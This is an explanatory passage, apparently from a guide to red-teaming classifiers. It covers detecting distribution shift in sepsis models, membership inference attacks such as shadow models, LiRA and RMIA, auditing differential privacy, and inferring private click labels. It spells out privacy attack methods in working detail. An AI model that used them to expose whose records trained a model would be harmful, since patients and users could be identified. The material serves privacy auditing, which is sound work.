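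A gap between groups also doesn't prove that the model uses a shortcut. Patients with drains may have had larger collapses, which are easier to see with or without the tube. To tell these explanations apart, a tester can cover the drain in an image and check whether the score falls, then cover a similar area elsewhere in the same image as a control.

### Noticing a shift without new labels

Medical labels arrive late and take a lot of expert time to produce, but a hospital has the model's scores immediately. It can compare last month's scores with those from when it validated the model. A two-sample test measures how surprising the difference would be if both sets came from the same distribution.

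Testers often use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare a model's scores from two periods. For every score, the tester computes the share of patients at or below it in each period, and finds the largest gap between the two shares. With 1,000 patients in each period, chance produces a gap of more than about 6.1 percentage points only 5% of the time. If the model flagged 17% of patients in the old period and flags 24% now, the gap is at least 7 points and the test detects a shift. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2019) compared several ways of detecting shifts that they had introduced into image collections. Tests on a trained classifier's outputs did best overall.

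Each patient should contribute one score to the test, such as the highest of the stay. The revised sepsis model at Michigan made a median of 93 predictions per patient, and a test that counted each prediction as a separate patient would raise constant false alarms. Even with one score per patient, a hospital that tests every week at the 5% level should expect two or three false alarms a year.

Another method compares the inputs directly by training a second classifier to tell old from new. If its accuracy stays near 50% on examples it wasn't trained on, it can't tell them apart. Hölzl and colleagues used this test to check whether rotating images by quarter turns was detectable. The second classifier was right 50.2% of the time on tissue slides, which have no right way up, and 87.6% of the time on photographs of aircraft.

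If the test detects a shift, the error table from the original validation can suggest what has changed. Suppose the model has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%. Let π be the prevalence, the share of patients who are ill. The share that the model flags is then

flagged = 0.80 × π + 0.10 × (1 − π).

Solving for π gives

π = (flagged − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10).

If the model flags 24% of patients, the estimated prevalence is 0.14 / 0.70, or 20%. For 1,000 patients, the alerts divide as follows.

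| | 10% prevalence | 20% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients flagged | 80 | 160 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 90 | 80 |
| All patients flagged | 170 | 240 |
| Alerts that are correct | 47% | 67% |

With more than two classes, the same reasoning gives one equation per class, and the tester solves the equations together. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) developed this method for classifiers whose inner workings are unknown.

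The estimate is less certain for a weaker model because the divisor, the difference between the two rates, is smaller. In the example the divisor is 0.70, so an error of one percentage point in the flagged share changes the estimated prevalence by 1.4 points. The original sepsis model's rates at Michigan were 33% and 17%, so its divisor is 0.16 and the same error changes the estimate by about six points.

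### One alert rate, two explanations

The calculation assumes label shift, in which the class frequencies change but each class still looks the same. Suppose instead that prevalence stays at 10%, but a new laboratory machine gives slightly different readings and the false positive rate rises to 17.8%. The model still flags 80 of the 100 ill patients, and now flags 160 of the 900 healthy ones. Only 33% of these 240 alerts are correct, but because the total is the same as before, the formula would still give a prevalence of 20%.

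Estimating sepsis prevalence with another hospital's true and false positive rates can give a badly wrong answer. At MetroHealth, the revised model's true positive rate was 60% and its false positive rate was 4%. At Michigan, the false positive rate was 17%, and 4.1% of the patients in the analysis had sepsis. With MetroHealth's rates, the formula would put Michigan's prevalence at about 26%. The two sites use different thresholds and separately adapted models, so nobody should borrow rates between them, but a hospital's own rates can also drift after validation and cause the same kind of error.

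A tester can check the assumption by repeating the estimate at another threshold. Suppose the validated rates at a higher threshold were 50% and 2%, and the model now flags 6% of patients there. The formula gives (0.06 − 0.02) / (0.50 − 0.02), or about 8%. One population can't have a prevalence of both 20% and 8%, so something other than prevalence has changed. An estimate below zero or above 100% is a similar warning. Agreement between thresholds supports the assumption but doesn't prove it, since a change could affect both estimates in the same way.

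The COVID-19 pandemic caused a real distribution shift, but its meaning is uncertain. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts from the original model in the three weeks before and the three weeks after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020, after nurses complained that there were too many.

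Part of the rise could have happened without any change in the model's behaviour, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations and the number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634. If the patients who stayed away would have caused no alerts, the original 953 daily alerts would have come from 14% of the remaining patients. There were actually 1,363 alerts a day, so something else had changed too. The remaining patients may have been sicker, and the extra alerts could have been correct, or COVID-19 may have resembled bacterial sepsis closely enough to cause false alerts. Wong and colleagues didn't measure accuracy, so their figures don't show which explanation is right. They point out that even correct alerts can be a burden, and that hospitals had designed their response to alerts around bacterial sepsis.

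A detected shift can thus leave a classifier as useful as before, or even more useful. In the worked example, the rise in prevalence makes alerts more reliable. With enough patients, a two-sample test will also detect differences too small to matter. With two groups of 100,000, for example, a change in the alert rate from 17.0% to 17.5% is statistically significant. The model can also get worse while the distribution of its scores stays the same, for example if it starts missing some ill patients and flagging an equal number of healthy ones.

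Answering this question requires labels, but a small number may be enough. If doctors review the records of 50 flagged patients, they can easily tell whether about 67% or about 33% of the alerts are correct. Finding missed cases takes more work. At 20% prevalence, the example model leaves 760 of 1,000 patients unflagged, and only 40 of those 760 are ill, so reviewing 50 unflagged patients would find two or three missed cases.

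## An image classifier that reveals which pictures it was trained on

A hospital that lets outsiders query a classifier may also reveal whose records it was trained on. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues tested this in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016), using 67,330 records of hospital stays that Texas had released. Each record has 6,170 yes-or-no features covering the patient's age, diagnoses (such as schizophrenia) and causes of injury (such as drug misuse). The researchers uploaded 10,000 records to a Google service, which trained a model to predict which of 100 procedures was a patient's main one. They could query the model but not inspect it.

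They then tried to identify which records the model had been trained on. Half of the test records were in the training set, so guessing would be right half the time. For half of the procedures, more than 70% of the records they identified as training records really were. For more than 20 procedures, the figure was above 85%.

The attacker in this test already has the whole record, including its label, but learning that the record was in the training data can still reveal a medical fact about the person. (An attacker who lacks only the label attempts label inference, which the advertising case covers.) If a hospital trains a dosage model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone whose record was in the training data has that disease. Gaucher, Linder and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks*, give the example of medical studies that compare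 people who have a rare condition with people who don't, where learning that someone is in the first group reveals their diagnosis.

Researchers usually develop these attacks on CIFAR-10 because its images raise no privacy concerns and they can train hundreds of networks on it with little compute. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) trained a network on a random half of the 50,000 training photographs and kept the other 25,000 as non-members. The network classified 92% of new images correctly.

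### A threshold on the loss

The simplest test works because training lowers the loss on the training examples. The attacker queries the network with an image, computes the loss for the correct label, and guesses that the image was in the training set if the loss is below a threshold.

This attack was right 60% of the time on Carlini and colleagues' network. Much of that success can come from checking only whether the network classifies an image correctly. The network classified all its training images correctly but only 92% of the others, so an attacker who guessed "member" after every correct answer would be right 54% of the time.

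The test is least accurate on the images that the attacker is most confident are members. Of the 1% of images with the lowest loss, only 48% were members, slightly worse than guessing. An ordinary photograph of a frog has a low loss whether or not the network was trained on it, so a very low loss mostly means that the image is easy to classify. A very high loss is much more informative, because the network has fitted its training images. The 1% of images with the highest loss were all non-members.

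### Shadow models

An attacker can learn to tell whether a picture was in a classifier's training set by training other models, called shadow models, on data the attacker knows. Shokri and colleagues did this in four steps.

1. Collect records similar to the target's training data.
2. Train several shadow models in the same way as the target, each on a different random selection of these records.
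3. Query each shadow model with records from its own training set and with other records, and mark the outputs "in" or "out".
4. Train a classifier to tell the two kinds of output apart, and apply it to the target's outputs.

The attack used ten shadow models for the Texas records and 100 for CIFAR-10. The attacker needs little real data. Against another Google model, which classified shoppers by their purchases, the attack had a median accuracy of 94% when the shadow models were trained on real records and 90% when they were trained on invented ones.

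However, the classifier from step 4 applies the same rule to every record in a class. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019) cites earlier results in which a simple threshold on the network's confidence was almost as accurate as such a classifier. Neither method accounts for some records being easier to classify than others.

Shadow models are more useful when the attacker studies one image at a time. If half the shadow models were trained with a given image and half without it, their outputs show how the target would probably respond to it in each case.

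### The likelihood ratio attack

The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues introduced, works this way. The attacker takes p, the probability that a model gives to the right class, and converts it to a score:

score = ln(p / (1 − p)).

A probability of 0.996 becomes a score of about 5.5. The conversion is useful because the scores of many models on the same image roughly follow a bell curve, which probabilities and losses don't. The attacker therefore needs only one mean and standard deviation for the models trained with the image and another for those trained without it.

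Suppose the mean score for an image is 5 if the training data included it and 3 if they didn't, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The target's score is 5.5. The likelihood ratio compares the heights of the two bell curves at that score:

ratio = exp(−(5.5 − 5)² / 2) / exp(−(5.5 − 3)² / 2) = 0.882 / 0.044 ≈ 20.

A score of 5.5 is about 20 times as likely if the image was in the training data as if it wasn't. An easier image might have a mean score of 8 when it is in the training data and 7.8 when it isn't, and a score of 8 from the target network. Its loss is about a twelfth as large, so the loss test would rank it as more likely to be a member. But its likelihood ratio is only 1.02, because the network would have given it nearly the same score without training on it.

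With a ratio of 20, the probability that the image is a member depends on what fraction of the candidates are members. It is about 95% if half of them are, but only about 2% if one in 1,000 is.

LiRA takes a lot of computation, but the attacker can use the same shadow models to test many images. Carlini and colleagues trained 256 shadow models on random halves of the data, so that each image was in the training sets of 128 models and not in the other 128. Each CIFAR-10 model took six minutes to train, so training all 256 one after another would take about 26 hours.

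The attacker must normally know which record to test before training the shadow models, because half of the models must include it. An offline version avoids this by training only models without the record. The attacker then calculates how unusual the target's score would be for a non-member. In the first example, a score of 5.5 is 2.5 standard deviations above the non-member mean of 3, and 0.6% of models trained without the image would give it a score that high.

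### Why average accuracy misleads

Carlini and colleagues compared LiRA with earlier attacks on CIFAR-10 by two measures. The first is accuracy, the share of correct guesses when half the images come from the training set. The second is the number of training images the attacker identifies when the threshold is set so that the attacker wrongly flags only 0.1% of the other images.

| Attack | Accuracy | Members found at a 0.1% false positive rate |
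|---|---|---|
| Threshold on the loss | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Classifier trained on shadow models' outputs | 59.6% | 0.3% |
| Separate loss threshold for each image | 56.3% | 1.7% |
| Confident guesses about unusual images only | 53.5% | 2.2% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% |

The third and fourth attacks are less accurate than a simple threshold on the loss, but far better at a low false positive rate. Two imaginary attacks show how this can happen. The first identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else. The second is right 50.05% of the time about each person. Only the first can expose anyone, even though both have an accuracy of 50.05%.

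As with the spam filter, false positives matter more when few candidates are real positives. Shokri and colleagues' attack on a CIFAR-10 network trained on 15,000 images found almost all the members, and 71% of the images it identified were members. Since half the test images were members, it must have wrongly identified about 41% of the non-members. If only one candidate in 100 were a member, just 2% of the images it identified would be members. At a 0.1% false positive rate, LiRA's figure would be about 46%.

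LiRA's 8.4% amounts to about 2,100 of the 25,000 members in the test, with 25 false positives among the 25,000 non-members. At a false positive rate of 0.001%, it found 2.2% of the members. That false positive rate amounts to a quarter of an image per test, so the estimate depends on combining ten repetitions of the attack, with only two or three false positives in total.

### Cheaper and newer attacks

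The robust membership inference attack (RMIA) needs fewer shadow models. The attacker divides the target model's confidence in an image's correct class by the shadow models' average confidence in that class. If the target's confidence is 0.99 and the average is 0.90, the ratio is 1.10. The attacker then computes the same ratio for many other images. One of these might have a ratio of 0.80 / 0.82, or 0.98, which is lower than the first image's. The first image's membership score is the share of comparison images whose ratios are lower than its own by at least a chosen margin.

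*Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (Niu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) combined LiRA and RMIA in an attack called PL-MIA. It computes LiRA's likelihood ratio for each image and then compares images in pairs, as RMIA does. RMIA counts only whether an image wins each comparison, while PL-MIA also uses the size of the difference, so a few large differences can outweigh many small ones.

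The table gives their CIFAR-10 results with 254 shadow models, averaged over ten target networks. For each image, the offline attacks use only the 127 models trained without it.

| | Online, AUC | Online, members found at a 0.01% false positive rate | Offline, AUC | Offline, members found at a 0.01% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA | 0.721 | 3.27% | 0.553 | 1.33% |
| RMIA | 0.722 | 4.35% | 0.716 | 4.03% |
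| PL-MIA | 0.725 | 4.45% | 0.712 | 4.56% |

Niu and colleagues report that PL-MIA improves the true positive rate by over 25% when false positives are rare. That is a relative gain, and the absolute gains on CIFAR-10 are small. With no false positives, the online attack found 3.43% of members and RMIA found 2.79%. That 0.64-point difference is about as large as the typical variation between target networks. The evidence is stronger on CIFAR-100, where PL-MIA found 13.2% and RMIA found 10.4%.

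A rate measured at "no false positives" also varies a lot, because it depends on the single non-member with the highest score. Even if none of 25,000 non-members passes the threshold, the actual false positive rate could be as high as 0.012%, at 95% confidence.

The ranking changes when there are too few shadow models to estimate the spread of the scores reliably. With four shadow models on CIFAR-100, RMIA had an AUC of 0.895, LiRA 0.877 and PL-MIA 0.676. Pooling estimates from several altered copies of each image raised PL-MIA's AUC to 0.860, still below the other two.

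The offline version of LiRA also did much worse here than in the original paper, where Carlini and colleagues found its true positive rate at most 20% lower than the online version's. *PrivacyGuard* (Melis, Grange and colleagues, 2025), which describes a set of privacy tests that Meta has released for anyone to use, reports a similar weakness in offline LiRA. In a small demonstration on CIFAR-10 with seven shadow models, online LiRA had an AUC of 0.607 and offline LiRA 0.530. RMIA reached 0.567 with three.

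### What differential privacy promises

These results depend on the attacks that the testers chose. Differential privacy instead limits what *any* attack can achieve. It is a property of the training procedure, which has to involve some randomness. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let S be any set of models that training might produce. The procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such D, D′ and S,

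Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S] + δ.

The allowance δ is usually tiny, so if ε is also small, adding or removing one person's record barely changes the probability of any outcome. Developers achieve this by adding carefully measured noise during training, which usually makes the model less accurate.

The definition leads directly to a test. Let D contain the record and D′ lack it, and let S be all the models that would make the attacker guess "member". The first probability is then the attack's true positive rate and the second is its false positive rate, so

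true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ.

Rearranging gives

ε ≥ ln((true positive rate − δ) / false positive rate).

Suppose an attack finds 10% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. If δ is zero and there is no sampling error, ε is at least ln(0.10 / 0.001) = ln 100, or about 4.6. An ε of 1 would allow a true positive rate of at most 0.27% at that false positive rate, so a developer who had claimed an ε of 1 would have made a mistake in the proof or the code.

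The formula gives another reason to prefer low false positive rates. An attack that finds 60% of members and wrongly identifies 40% of non-members has an accuracy of 60%, but it shows only that ε is at least ln 1.5, or 0.4. LiRA's 8.4% at 0.1% gives about 4.4. (The same argument applies to confident guesses of "non-member", and PrivacyGuard takes whichever bound is higher.)

Sampling error can weaken the bound considerably. If the 10% and 0.1% came from testing 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, the 0.1% would represent a single false positive. The data would be compatible with a true positive rate as low as 8.2% and a false positive rate as high as 0.56%. The tester could then claim only that ε is at least 2.7, with about 95% confidence.

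In their demonstration, Melis and colleagues report an "empirical epsilon" of 2.37 for online LiRA and 1.11 for offline LiRA, at the threshold that finds 1% of members. Red teams should be careful with such figures because PrivacyGuard's final result is the highest upper end of the 95% confidence intervals across all the thresholds it tries, and a guaranteed minimum would have to come from the lower end. For RMIA, one interval ran from −0.75 to 1.76. Since ε can't be negative, that result is compatible with no leakage at this threshold.

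### Auditing with one training run

Differential privacy is defined by comparing models trained with and without one record, so the most direct audit would train hundreds of models each way. An owner whose model takes weeks to train can't do that, but can use a single-run audit, which tests many records in one model.

1. Choose a set of test records, called canaries.
2. Toss a coin for each canary and add it to the training data if the coin lands heads.
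3. Train the model once.
4. Have the attacker, who doesn't know the results of the tosses, guess which canaries were included. The attacker may skip any that seem doubtful.
5. Count the correct guesses.

The canaries all affect the same model, so the tester can't treat them as independent experiments. Melis and colleagues describe a theorem that deals with this. If training is differentially private and δ is zero, the number of correct guesses is no more likely to be high than the number of heads from a biased coin that lands heads with probability

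e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

If ε is 1, the attacker has at most a 73% chance of guessing correctly whether a canary was in the training set. Suppose the attacker guesses for 100 canaries and gets 95 right. That would be extremely unlikely with a 73% chance of being right each time. The chance would have to be at least about 90% for the attacker to get 95 or more right at least 5% of the time, and 90% corresponds to an ε of about 2.2. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that ε is at least 2.2.

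The number of guesses limits what the audit can show, so even 100 correct guesses out of 100 would prove only that ε is at least 3.5. Guessing about more canaries can raise that limit, but only if the extra guesses are nearly as accurate. A newer method, included in PrivacyGuard, gives tighter bounds by considering the whole trade-off between false positives and missed members. In a demonstration with 2,000 canaries and artificial scores, it produced a bound of 5.36 from 249 correct guesses.

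A single-run audit still needs planning, because the coin tosses that decide which canaries to include must happen before training starts. The result also depends on the choice of canaries, since ordinary records may show little leakage even if the training procedure would expose an unusual one.

### When members and non-members differ

The most serious error in membership tests is choosing non-members that differ from the members in some way besides not being in the training set. A method can then appear to succeed without using the model at all.

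Suppose a hospital trains a classifier on records from 2019 to 2022, and the tester uses records from 2023 as non-members. The hospital stopped using a certain blood test at the end of 2022, and 30% of the older records mention it. Someone who guesses "member" whenever a record mentions the blood test will find 30% of the members with no false positives. By these numbers, the method is far better than LiRA, but it doesn't measure leakage from the classifier, because it would work equally well if the hospital had never trained one.

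An attacker who queries the model can also mistake distribution shift for evidence of membership, and the error is harder to notice. If the classifier is less confident on records from 2023 because of distribution shift, the attacker may take the lower confidence as a sign that the records weren't in the training data. The resulting estimate of ε would be meaningless.

To remedy this, the tester takes a pool of eligible records before training and decides by coin toss whether to include each one. Members and non-members then differ only by chance, so a method that ignores the model will on average have equal true and false positive rates. Carlini et al. and Niu et al. both split their images at random for this reason.

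If the model already exists, the non-members can come from a test set that the developers split off at random. A test set of later records is unsuitable here, although splitting by date is right for measuring how a malware detector ages. Newly collected photographs are also risky, since even careful attempts to reproduce ImageNet produced less clear images than the original.

To check for the problem, a tester can train a classifier to tell members from non-members using only the records, as in the test for distribution shift. If that classifier does better than guessing, the membership test needs new non-members.

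The tester also has to control the images submitted to the classifier. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* that tiny changes to images outside the training set can make membership attacks identify them as training images. A positive result is therefore weak evidence if the person who supplied the image had a reason to alter it.

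### The most exposed records

Carlini and colleagues trained 1,024 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10. For individual images, they compared the losses of networks that had been trained on the image with the losses of those that hadn't. The two sets of losses were almost the same for some images and hardly overlapped for others.

The most exposed images are those that a network gets wrong if it wasn't trained on them but fits easily if it was. An ordinary photograph of a truck adds little to what the network can learn from thousands of other trucks. An unusual one resembles few other images, so the network has to memorise it. If such an image had a mean score of 5 when included and −2 when excluded, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases, a target score of 5 would give a likelihood ratio of more than 40 billion. The attacker could be very confident that the image was in the training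 set, but the ratio itself shouldn't be taken literally, because a few hundred shadow models are too few to check whether the scores follow a bell curve that far from the mean.

One of the older attacks in the table exploits this by making confident guesses only about the 10% of images least similar to any other. Its accuracy over all images is therefore poor, but it finds more training images than most attacks when few false positives are allowed. In a medical dataset, the least typical records would probably belong to patients with rare diseases or unusual combinations of conditions, who may also be harmed most if their presence in the dataset is revealed.

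Models also differ in how much they reveal. LiRA identified 27.6% of members on CIFAR-100 at a false positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 8.4% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-100 network was only 60% accurate on new images despite fitting its training images perfectly. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that LiRA's success closely follows the ratio of a model's test loss to its training loss. A model's owner can calculate this ratio without running an attack.

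The ratio is a useful warning, but a small gap between training and test performance doesn't guarantee privacy. Carlini and colleagues found that, at very low false positive rates, CIFAR-10 networks were easier to attack than ImageNet networks, even though they were 90% accurate on new images and the ImageNet networks only 65%. Adversarial training can also change how much a network reveals, as the clinical case will show.

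Decision trees, like neural networks, can reveal which records they were trained on. Niu and colleagues tested the PL-MIA attack on decision-tree models trained on shopping records. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, it identified 6% of the training records when the trees were at most three levels deep and 31% when they could have seven levels. Deeper trees can single out smaller groups of records.

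### What a failed attack leaves unproved

On CIFAR-10, at a 0.1% false positive rate, the loss threshold attack identified none of the training images, while LiRA identified 8.4% of them. When an attack fails to identify training images, it may only mean that the attack was weak.

A strong attack can also fail because the tester used too few shadow models. On CIFAR-100, PL-MIA identified 0.01% of members with four shadow models, 13% with 64 and 17% with 254, all at a false positive rate of 0.01%. A report that names the attack but not the number of shadow models omits the most important detail in this case.

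Unsuitable data can have the same effect. Thaker, Kale and colleagues (2026) considered auditors who have no examples of the class they want to test in *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes*. For instance, an auditor checking whether a model was trained on images of child sexual abuse can't legally collect such images to train shadow models. A shadow model trained without examples of a class gives that class a probability of almost zero. Any reasonable confidence from the target model then looks like evidence of membership, even for images the target wasn't trained on.

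Thaker and colleagues simulated this by withholding one of 20 broad CIFAR-100 classes at a time from the attacker. At a false positive rate of 1%, offline LiRA, the usual method, found an average of 1.4% of members in the withheld class, barely better than guessing. Another attack found 3.8%, so LiRA had missed most of the leak. The other attack trains a single model to predict, from the image, the score that only 1% of non-members should exceed, and it can apply patterns from familiar classes to new ones.

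As with attacks on image defences, a red team should check that its attack works on an easy target, such as a model trained for too long on a small part of the data. Even if the attack passes this check, an average over 25,000 people could hide a few who are badly exposed, so the team should include unusual records and report their results separately.

Only a proven guarantee such as differential privacy can rule out attacks that nobody has tried, and then only up to the stated ε and if the code does what the proof assumes. Such a guarantee may also be impossible at the accuracy the owner wants. Gaucher and colleagues describe a result for a much simpler task than classification, estimating the average of many measurements in a population. When the dataset has more measurements per person than people, any sufficiently accurate method lets an attacker identify at least one member with high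 probability and very few false positives.

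## Ad-click models and the recovery of private training labels

A membership inference attacker already has a person's whole record, including the label, but in online advertising the label may be the only private part of it. An advertising network knows which page a person visited and which advertisement appeared there, and it trains a classifier to predict clicks. Whether the person clicked could reveal debts, an illness or a plan to change jobs.

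Researchers often study this risk with click records released by Criteo, an advertising company. The dataset has more than four billion records from 24 days, each with 13 numerical features, 26 categorical features and a label of 1 for a click or 0 otherwise. In these tests, the attacker knows all the features of a training record, can query the trained classifier, and tries to infer the record's label.

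### 97% accuracy without a model

Only about 3% of the Criteo labels are clicks. An attacker who guesses "no click" for everyone is right about 97% of the time without querying the classifier, but never identifies anyone who clicked. An attacker who finds 60% of the clicks and wrongly flags 20% of the people who didn't click is a much greater threat to privacy, even though their accuracy is only 79%.

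Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Does Label Differential Privacy Prevent Label Inference Attacks?*, corrected for this by weighting each correct guess by 1 / (2 × the frequency of that label). A correctly guessed click counts for about 16.7 and a correctly guessed non-click for about 0.52. The average over all records is the mean of the share of clicks guessed correctly and the share of non-clicks guessed correctly. The attacker who always guesses "no click" scores (0% + 100%) / 2 = 50%, and the other scores (60% + 80%) / 2 = 70%.

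### Protecting only the label

Ordinary differential privacy protects the whole record, which is more than a data owner needs if the features are public. Label differential privacy protects only the label. Its definition compares two datasets that differ only in the label of one record, and is otherwise the same as the ordinary definition.

The oldest way to achieve this is randomised response, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 for surveys with embarrassing questions. Before training, a computer flips each click label with probability 1 / (1 + e^ε). If e^ε is 3 (an ε of about 1.1), it flips one label in four on average. The probability of a recorded "click" is then 75% if the person clicked and 25% if they didn't. The ratio between these probabilities is 3, the most the definition allows.

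When clicks are rare, this noise hides them well. Suppose 300 of 10,000 people clicked. On average, 225 of them keep their "click" label, but 2,425 of the other 9,700 people get a false one, so only 8.5% of the recorded clicks are real. Even an attacker who could read the noisy labels directly would do best to guess "no click" for everyone. The noise also makes it harder for the classifier to learn who clicks.

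### The simple prediction attack

The easiest way to attack a trained classifier is to submit the features of a training record and take the classifier's prediction as the label. Wu and colleagues call this the simple prediction attack. The attack's accuracy equals the classifier's accuracy on its training data.

They tried it on CIFAR-10, treating each image's class as private, with several training methods that satisfy label differential privacy. LP-1ST limits randomised response to the classes that another model predicts are likely for the image. PATE-FM divides the labels among many "teacher" models and trains a final model on noisy counts of their votes. ALIBI adds noise to each label once, then repeatedly re-estimates the original label using the predictions of the model being trained.

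| Training method | Guaranteed ε | Accuracy on new images | Training labels recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| PATE-FM | 1.0 | 92.4% | 92.1% |
| ALIBI | 1.0 | 67.5% | 69.6% |
| LP-1ST, guided by a model trained on other data | 1.0 | 89.5% | 89.8% |
| LP-1ST, guided by a model trained on other data | 0.1 | 87.6% | 86.9% |

The attack in the last row recovers 87% of the labels because the classifier has learned to recognise what the images show, such as frogs. It is just as accurate on new images, whose labels it never used, and it would recognise a particular frog whether or not that photograph's label had been in the training data. The result is therefore consistent with the guarantee that, with an ε of 0.1, changing one label can alter the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most about 1.11.

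Wu and colleagues proved that no value of ε above zero can guarantee an attack accuracy below 100%. Their proof uses an extreme case in which everyone in group A clicks and nobody in group B does. Randomised response with an ε of 0.1 leaves each label correct with a probability of 52.5%, and the classifier predicts the majority noisy label in each group. With 1,000 people in a group, the majority is right about 94% of the time. With 10,000, it is almost always right, and so is an attacker who copies the classifier's predictions. No one's label has leaked, because changing one label in 10,000 almost never changes the majority. An attacker who already knew how each group behaves could infer the labels without the classifier.

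### A limit on the attacker's advantage

A guarantee can instead limit how much an attacker gains over someone who knows the features and the general pattern but has no information from the training labels. Wu and colleagues define

advantage = accuracy of the attack − accuracy of the best label-independent guess,

and prove that, when δ is zero,

advantage ≤ 1 − 2 / (1 + e^ε).

If e^ε is 3, the limit is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. In a task with many classes, if the best guess from the features is right 30% of the time, no attack can be right more than 80% of the time.

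The limit comes from comparing the model with one retrained after replacing one person's label with a fixed value. The retrained model contains no information about the real label, so an attack on it can't beat the best guess made without the label. Label differential privacy allows the attack's chance of success to differ between the two models by a factor of at most 3, and the same applies to its chance of failure. Under both conditions, the chance of success can differ by at most 0.5, from 0.25 to 0.75.

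The limit is about 0.05 for an ε of 0.1, 0.46 for 1, 0.76 for 2 and 0.96 for 4. For click data, even a limit of 0.46 is close to useless, because the best guess between two labels is right at least half the time and no attack can improve on that by more than 0.5. The proof also assumes that labels are independent once the features are known. If someone sees the same advertisement five times, the five labels are probably related, and an attacker could learn about one from the others.

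On Criteo, Wu and colleagues trained classifiers made of decision trees on 800,000 records. The best possible label-independent guess for this data is unknown, so they used the highest weighted score any of their models achieved on test records, 0.676, as the baseline. With an ε of 8, the simple prediction attack scored slightly higher than this baseline. With an ε of 2, it scored lower but still got about 97% of the labels right by predicting "no click" for almost every record.

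This is weak evidence that an ε of 8 is safe, because the simple prediction attack isn't designed to find labels that the model has memorised. Some of the privacy also came from models that had learned almost nothing. The average loss on test records was 0.123 without protection and 0.135 for a constant prediction of 3%. At an ε of 2, the best protected model had a loss of 0.151, so an advertiser would have done better by predicting 3% every time.

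### When a general pattern looks like a leak

An older dispute about medical data involved the same distinction. Warfarin is a blood thinner whose safe dose depends partly on a patient's genes. In 2014, Matthew Fredrikson and others showed that someone who knew a patient's dose and basic details could use a dosing model to infer the patient's genetic markers, which they called model inversion. But the relationship between genes and dose is biological, so a similar inference works for patients whose records were not used to build the model. If 70% of patients on a low dose carry a certain variant, guessing that a low-dose patient carries it is right 70% of the time, whether or not that patient took part in the study.

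A test for recovering a missing label, as in advertising, needs the same baseline as a test for recovering a missing feature, as in the warfarin case. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, compared attacks on a model with imputation, the standard statistical practice of filling in missing values from other data. They tried to infer gender, race or ethnicity in Texas hospital records and US census records. Most of the attacks put each possible value into the record, queried the model, and compared its confidence in the correct label. Always guessing the most common value beat three of the four attacks in three of four tests. The fourth attack combined the model's output with imputation and was about as accurate as imputation alone.

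The model was more useful to attackers who had little data of their own. The table gives the share of correct guesses among the 100 patients the attacker considered most likely to be Hispanic. About 28% of all patients were Hispanic.

| Attacker's method | 5,000 records of their own | 500 records | 50 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation without the model | 62% | 39% | 24% |
| Black-box attack | 60% | 42% | 33% |
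| White-box attack | 64% | 51% | 50% |

The differences in the first column are within the margin of error. With only 50 records, white-box access doubled the attacker's success. The white-box attack found the ten units in the network whose activity was most closely related to ethnicity and averaged their outputs. Differentially private training didn't prevent it, because the attack mostly exploited what the model had learned about the population, which any useful model has to learn.

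Jayaraman and Evans still consider this a privacy risk, since the patient's ethnicity becomes known either way. But it isn't leakage of the patient's own training record, and the remedies are different. A red team can tell them apart with two comparisons. Running the attack with and without the model shows how much the model helps an attacker. Running it on training records and on new records from the same source shows how much of the attack's success depends on the model having trained on those particular people.

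### Planting random labels

In *Antipodes of Label Differential Privacy* (2021), Malek, Mironov and colleagues removed the general pattern by changing 1,000 training labels to randomly chosen wrong classes, then trained one model on the result. A photograph of a frog might get the label "truck". The attacker is told that the label is either "truck" or another randomly chosen wrong class, such as "ship", and picks the one to which the model assigns the higher confidence. The photograph gives no evidence for either label, so an attacker who does better than 50% must be exploiting what the model memorised.

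The attacker guesses only when the model's confidence in one of the two classes is above 99%. As in the single-run audit, the odds of a correct guess give a lower bound on ε. An accuracy of 75% means odds of 3 to 1, so ε is at least ln 3, or about 1.1, before allowing for sampling error. The table shows the results for PATE-FM and ALIBI, which were tuned to similar accuracy.

| Dataset and method | Model accuracy | Guaranteed ε | Measured ε (95% interval) |
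|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PATE-FM | 93.7% | 1.6 | 0.0–0.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ALIBI | 94.0% | 8.0 | 2.9–4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, PATE-FM | 69.9% | 715 | 0.4–1.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ALIBI | 71.4% | 6.3 | 2.8–3.5 |

This attack recovered far fewer labels from the CIFAR-100 model trained with PATE-FM than from the one trained with ALIBI, even though PATE-FM's proven ε of 715 guarantees practically no protection. PATE-FM may leak much less than its proof allows, or the attack may be poorly suited to it. Malek and colleagues favour the first explanation but warn that better attacks could overturn any measured value. A model owner choosing between the two methods would need both the proven and measured values, and would also need to know that PATE-FM took at least 1,000 times as much computation.

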